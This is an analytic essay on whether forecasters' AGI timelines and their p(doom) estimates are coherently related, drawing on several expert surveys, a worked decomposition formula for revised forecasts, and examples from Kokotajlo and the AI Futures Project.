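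Even the negative sign doesn't show that the respondents had falling risk curves. Suppose two people both think AGI carries a 30% risk whenever it arrives. One gives it a 95% chance of arriving in time to cause a catastrophe before 2100, and the other gives it 60%. Their overall estimates of the risk are 28.5% and 18%. The person with the shorter timeline gives the higher estimate, though neither thinks a later arrival would make AGI safer.

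The wording probably made respondents' answers less closely correlated than their beliefs, because people may have been answering slightly different questions. The question about risk covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, and one respondent was mainly worried about events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another wouldn't count humanity as disempowered if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. Several said that including manual jobs made their AGI dates later.

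### Who was in the room

The organisers acknowledged that their sample leans towards people who think existential risk deserves special attention. It also leaves out anyone who didn't agree to publication, and we don't know whether their answers differed.

A commenter on the results complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent believers in those ideas, and then polled them. One of the organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos, but this doesn't address the complaint about how attendees were chosen.

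Selection can distort the correlation as well as the averages. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 has little reason to build a career around AI risk unless she thinks the danger is very great, while someone who expects it in 2029 might do so even if she puts the risk at 10%. This selection links late dates with high risk estimates among the participants, which works against the negative correlation of −0.25 that the organisers found. The correlation could be more negative in a broader group.

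### Older surveys

The earlier evidence is thinner. In 2022 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts checked three pairs of questions in that year's survey of machine-learning researchers, as he describes in a note to *Against a General Factor of Doom*. Only one pair compared a timeline (the probability of human-level AI within ten years) with a risk (the probability that people would lose control of such AI and go extinct). The other two compared timelines with how fast technology or AI would improve afterwards. None of the three looked correlated to him, but he gave no coefficients, and a correlation of −0.25 is hard to see by eye, so his result may not conflict with the summit's.

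Conjecture (2023), a London AI alignment company, surveyed its staff in April of that year. The 22 people who answered each risk question gave a median probability of 70% that AI people couldn't control would cause extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment, and 80% when deliberate misuse counted too. Eighteen people gave a date for AGI, most often 2030 or 2035. These answers are weak evidence of a link between short timelines and high risk, because all the respondents had chosen to work at the same company and Conjecture didn't report which dates went with which risks. Their median dates ran only from 2027 to 2035, so even a strong relationship might have been hard to detect. They had also seen Metaculus's forecast of 2031 while answering, which Conjecture suspects influenced them.

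The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, drew a much wider range of opinion than the summit. If we exclude seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of its experts and superforecasters put the risk of AI causing extinction by 2100 between about 0.0001% and 37%. The lowest answer at the summit was 5%, so we can learn very little from a correlation measured there about people who think the risk is one in a million.

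In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a later survey of 111 AI experts, Field (2025) asked when people *should* build AGI, not when they will, and didn't report anyone's p(doom). The most relevant question was whether AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% agreed. That question combines the date with the worry, so we can't learn from the answers how the two are related.

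Field found that attitudes came in clusters. Experts who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could always switch it off, that others overstated the catastrophic risks, and that AGI should come soon. Those who expected AI to develop a drive to preserve itself tended to take the risks more seriously. Only about a tenth of the people he emailed replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

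Surveys that ask the same people for an AGI date and a risk of catastrophe could be more useful for this comparison if they published how the two answers are related. Asking for the risk given AGI as well as the overall risk would also help.

### A mood or a model

If a better survey did find a strong correlation, it might mean that people had thought carefully about how timelines affect risk, or only that pessimistic people answer both questions pessimistically.

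Heninger suspects the second. He had read a survey in which the climate experts who expected the worst damage, and had the least faith in current efforts to prevent it, were the most opposed to geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for example to cool the planet). This seemed backwards to him because people who expect disaster should be more willing to consider other remedies. He guessed that each expert had an overall sense of how bad things were and answered every question based on it. He called this a "general factor of doom" and wondered whether people who work on AI alignment had one too.

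To find out, he proposed asking them nine questions with no obvious connection, including how soon AGI will come, how hard it is to teach an AI values, whether small alignment failures will come before catastrophic ones, and how hard it is to design good rules for AI research and to enforce them. He thought it would be surprising if the right answers to all nine were equally gloomy. The pandemic had surprised him in both directions, because scientists designed a good vaccine in two days while public health agencies did worse than he expected.

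A reader pointed out another explanation for the climate example. Experts who want deep cuts in emissions may see geoengineering as a rival policy. The more damage they expect, the more they want the cuts, and the less they want governments to have an alternative. Their answers would then follow from their view about policy, even if that view is mistaken.

Kokotajlo sympathised with Heninger but replied that timelines, takeoff speed and p(doom) should be strongly correlated. Early AGI and fast takeoff both leave less time to prepare, react and correct mistakes. He also expects the two to go together, for reasons like those in the section on takeoff. He was surprised that people's views on these questions weren't more correlated.

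Another reader then divided the gloomy beliefs in a useful way. If you think that today's research will stumble into AGI with little warning, you have a reason to expect short timelines, fast takeoff, trouble with alignment and poor coordination. But the same people often hold four other beliefs that this doesn't explain:

- Warning accidents won't improve anyone's behaviour at all.
- Somebody will pour money into AGI however hard others try to prevent it.
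- Narrower AI systems hardly matter.
- Computing power will keep getting cheaper at about the present rate.

Kokotajlo broadly agreed that these four should be only mildly correlated with timelines and takeoff speed, and that measuring the actual correlations would show how much of the bias there is. So the two men disagree less than it first seems. A strong correlation between short timelines and high risk wouldn't show whether people were answering from a mood, because we would expect it under either explanation. A strong correlation between short timelines and the belief that nobody will learn from accidents would be better evidence of a mood than one between short timelines and the belief that chips will keep getting cheaper, since cheaper chips really could bring AGI sooner.

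We can run a small version of this test on one person by checking whether their answers mix gloom and hope. One reader who answered all nine of Heninger's questions leaned towards short timelines and fast takeoff, and put the chance of extinction above 90% if nobody solves alignment. But they didn't expect it to be hard to teach an AI a value system, and they thought good rules for AI research would be fairly easy to design, though hard to enforce. Someone answering purely from a mood probably wouldn't make those exceptions.

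### A correlation between people says little about one person

Suppose one forecaster, Asha, has shorter timelines than another, Ben. Asha thinks the risk of AI catastrophe is 20% if AGI comes before 2040 and 10% if it comes later, while Ben thinks it is 60% and 40%.

| | Chance of AGI before 2040 | Chance of AGI later | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 80% | 20% | 18% |
| Ben | 20% | 80% | 44% |

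Both think later AGI is safer, and both have their arithmetic right. Ben's p(doom) is higher despite his longer timeline, because he thinks alignment is harder at every date than the other forecaster does. A survey of people like these would show a positive correlation between timeline length and p(doom), and a reader might wrongly conclude that they all thought delay was dangerous.

Readers can just as easily make the opposite mistake of taking a negative correlation across forecasters as evidence that they used risk curves. A hundred people could each choose a probability of catastrophe by mood and then choose a date to match it, and their answers could be perfectly negatively correlated even though none of them had a risk curve.

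A survey can therefore show that Ruth's pair is rare in a particular group, which is a reason to ask her for an explanation, but not that her explanation would be bad. If she has seen evidence that the group hasn't, or if the group selected its members for being worried, her pair could still be the most sensible one.

### When the timeline moves

Comparing one forecaster's answers over several years avoids much of this problem, because Asha's old answers are a better guide to her risk curve than Ben's answers are. If she changes her timeline but keeps the same risk curve, we can calculate what her new p(doom) should be.

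Let w and r be her old weights and conditional risks for each period, and w′ and r′ the new ones. The change in her p(doom) has two parts:

p′ − p = Σ (w′ − w) × r + Σ w′ × (r′ − r)

The first sum is the effect of the new dates on the old curve. The second is the effect of the new curve.

Suppose she used to give a 30% chance to AGI before 2035, with a 40% risk of catastrophe, and a 70% chance to later AGI, with a 20% risk. Her p(doom) was 26%. She now gives each period a 50% chance. If her risk estimate for each period hasn't changed, her p(doom) should rise to 30%. But if the news that shortened her timeline also included good results in safety research, she might cut the earlier risk from 40% to 30%. Her p(doom) would then fall from 26% to 25%, even though she expects AGI sooner.

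The first part can change her p(doom) by at most the amount of probability she moved between periods, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest points on her curve. She moved 20 points across a gap of 20 points, so the limit was 4 points. No curve has a gap of more than 100 points, so someone who moves 10 points of her timeline and raises her p(doom) by 30 must have changed her mind about something besides the date.

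One forecaster applied this reasoning without the algebra in a forum comment. After an AI breakthrough on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, their timeline had shortened to a median of about 2050, with a 20% chance of AI that transforms the world by 2036. They wrote that this should raise their p(doom) by 2100 "a bit", and expected to end up somewhere between 20% and 60%. They explained that the range was wide mostly because they were still working out their views on risk, not because of the breakthrough.

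Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) made a larger revision this year, roughly doubling its probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a little under 30%. If a reader makes the same change and thinks the eventual risk is 60% if automation comes by then and 40% if it comes later, her p(doom) should rise by about 3 points. A much bigger increase would be inconsistent with those risk estimates, though many people would announce one after reading that the chance of automation within three years had doubled. The post also describes its guesses as "pretty reflectively unstable", so a change of a few points in either number could be noise.

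*My AI vibes are shifting* lists news that makes AI more or less dangerous, and the time available is only one item on the list. The essay puts the median date for AGI at 2030, about six years after what it treats as the start of the AI boom, and describes a gap closer to twenty years as preferable. It lists a less stable international situation as a separate item that adds to the risk. A list like this makes it easy to see later whether a new p(doom) came from a change in timelines or from something else.

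### Kokotajlo's fall from 85% to 70%

In 2023 Kokotajlo wrote in a forum discussion that AI doom was 70% likely. Another participant remembered him giving 85% not long before and asked what had changed. (The comment doesn't carry his name in every copy, but its writer claims the 2021 scenario "What 2026 Looks Like", which Kokotajlo also claims in the announcement of *AI 2027*.)

The whole 15-point fall came from his risk curve, not his timeline. He said that AI capabilities were almost exactly on the path he had set out in that scenario, which led to an AI takeover in 2027, and that he had already allowed for big companies joining the race. The first sum in the formula was therefore about zero. In 2022 he had given a 90% risk for AGI arriving between 2025 and 2030. If he still put most of his probability on those years, that risk must have fallen too.

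Most of his reasons were political. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had said publicly that they were worried, and the public and elites had been more receptive to warnings about AI than he expected. Leading companies were saying that superintelligence might come soon, might kill everyone and needed regulation. He also mentioned some encouraging alignment research, though he thought it was nowhere near solving the problem. He now considered it less likely that companies would keep governments persuaded there was nothing to worry about until it was too late, but he still thought the most likely outcome was regulation that failed.

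His odds of doom fell from about 5.7 to 1 to 2.3 to 1. To justify that change, the news had to be about 2.4 times as likely in a world that survives as in one that doesn't. That ratio seems reasonable for several pieces of good news together, though perhaps a little high if he expected a takeover within four years, since governments are slow. He admitted that his p(doom) was much less stable than his timeline.

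Another participant agreed that events were going better than their median prediction, but had become *more* pessimistic. The worst futures had become less likely, but so had the best ones, in which AI stops improving before it reaches human level or humanity handles the risk especially well. A made-up example shows how both of them could be right by their own lights:

| Future | Probability | Risk |
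|---|---|---|
| Governments ignore the danger | 30% | 95% |
| Governments respond weakly | 50% | 70% |
| Governments respond very well | 20% | 10% |

The p(doom) here is about 66%. It falls to 53% if the news rules out only the first future, and rises to 70% if the news rules out both the first and the last. Judging a revision therefore requires knowing which futures the forecaster has ruled out. Losing the hope that AI would stop improving also shortens a timeline, so some of the second participant's extra pessimism may belong in the first sum.

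### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Kokotajlo and Lifland now regularly publish their timelines with colleagues. The AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model in December 2025 and a post in January 2026 to correct misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed. It published further updates in April, with the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and in August.

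It is a good sign if a forecaster's estimates have moved both up and down. A coherent forecaster's p(doom) today is the average of what it would be after each possible piece of news, weighted by how likely that news is. Suppose hers is 30%, and she sees a 40% chance that next year's models will alarm her enough to raise it to 45%. If they don't, her p(doom) has to fall to 20% (40% × 45% + 60% × 20% = 30%). Someone who raises her estimate after every alarming release and never lowers it after a quiet year breaks this rule, even if each increase seems sensible at the time. The rule also applies to the probability that AGI arrives by a given date.

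The August update moved the dates only slightly earlier. One of its methods estimates how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and extends the trend until AI could replace them. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI now doubles their speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that replacing them requires a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as one reading of surveys of Anthropic's staff suggests, this takes 15 months.

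Those six months matter a great deal to anyone planning for automated programming, but may hardly affect p(doom). On a risk curve that falls by one percentage point a year, like McAleese's, a six-month shift changes p(doom) by half a point. A small change in the median is also weak evidence about the rest of the timeline. In January, Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for superintelligence were 2027 and 2195, and Lifland's were 2028 and 2165.

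*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives new dates but no p(doom). An unchanged p(doom) would be easy to defend. The earlier dates raise the risk a little, but the update also revises the model to include the time it takes to train a new AI after a software improvement, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely and could lower the risk.

The new dates assume that no government slows AI down, but some of the old ones may not have. A reader who compares them could mistake this difference in assumptions for a change of mind.

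The assumption of no slowdown also means that an author's p(doom) could fall a long way without any change in the published dates. According to Axios, the project aims to delay superintelligence until 2040. If governments looked more likely to adopt that plan, people who think the extra years would help should lower their overall p(doom), but the forecast dates would stay the same.

### Asking about the old reasons

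We might learn more from Ruth's past forecasts than from any survey. Suppose that in 2020 she expected AGI in forty years and put the risk at 1%, because there was plenty of time to solve alignment. She now expects AGI in three years and still says 1%. Each pair is coherent, but she has lost her reason for the first 1% and needs to say what replaced it. New evidence could have lowered her risk curve enough to keep the total the same, for example. If her reason in 2020 had instead been that training on human writing makes AI easy to align, her timeline could shrink by decades without giving her any reason to change the 1%.
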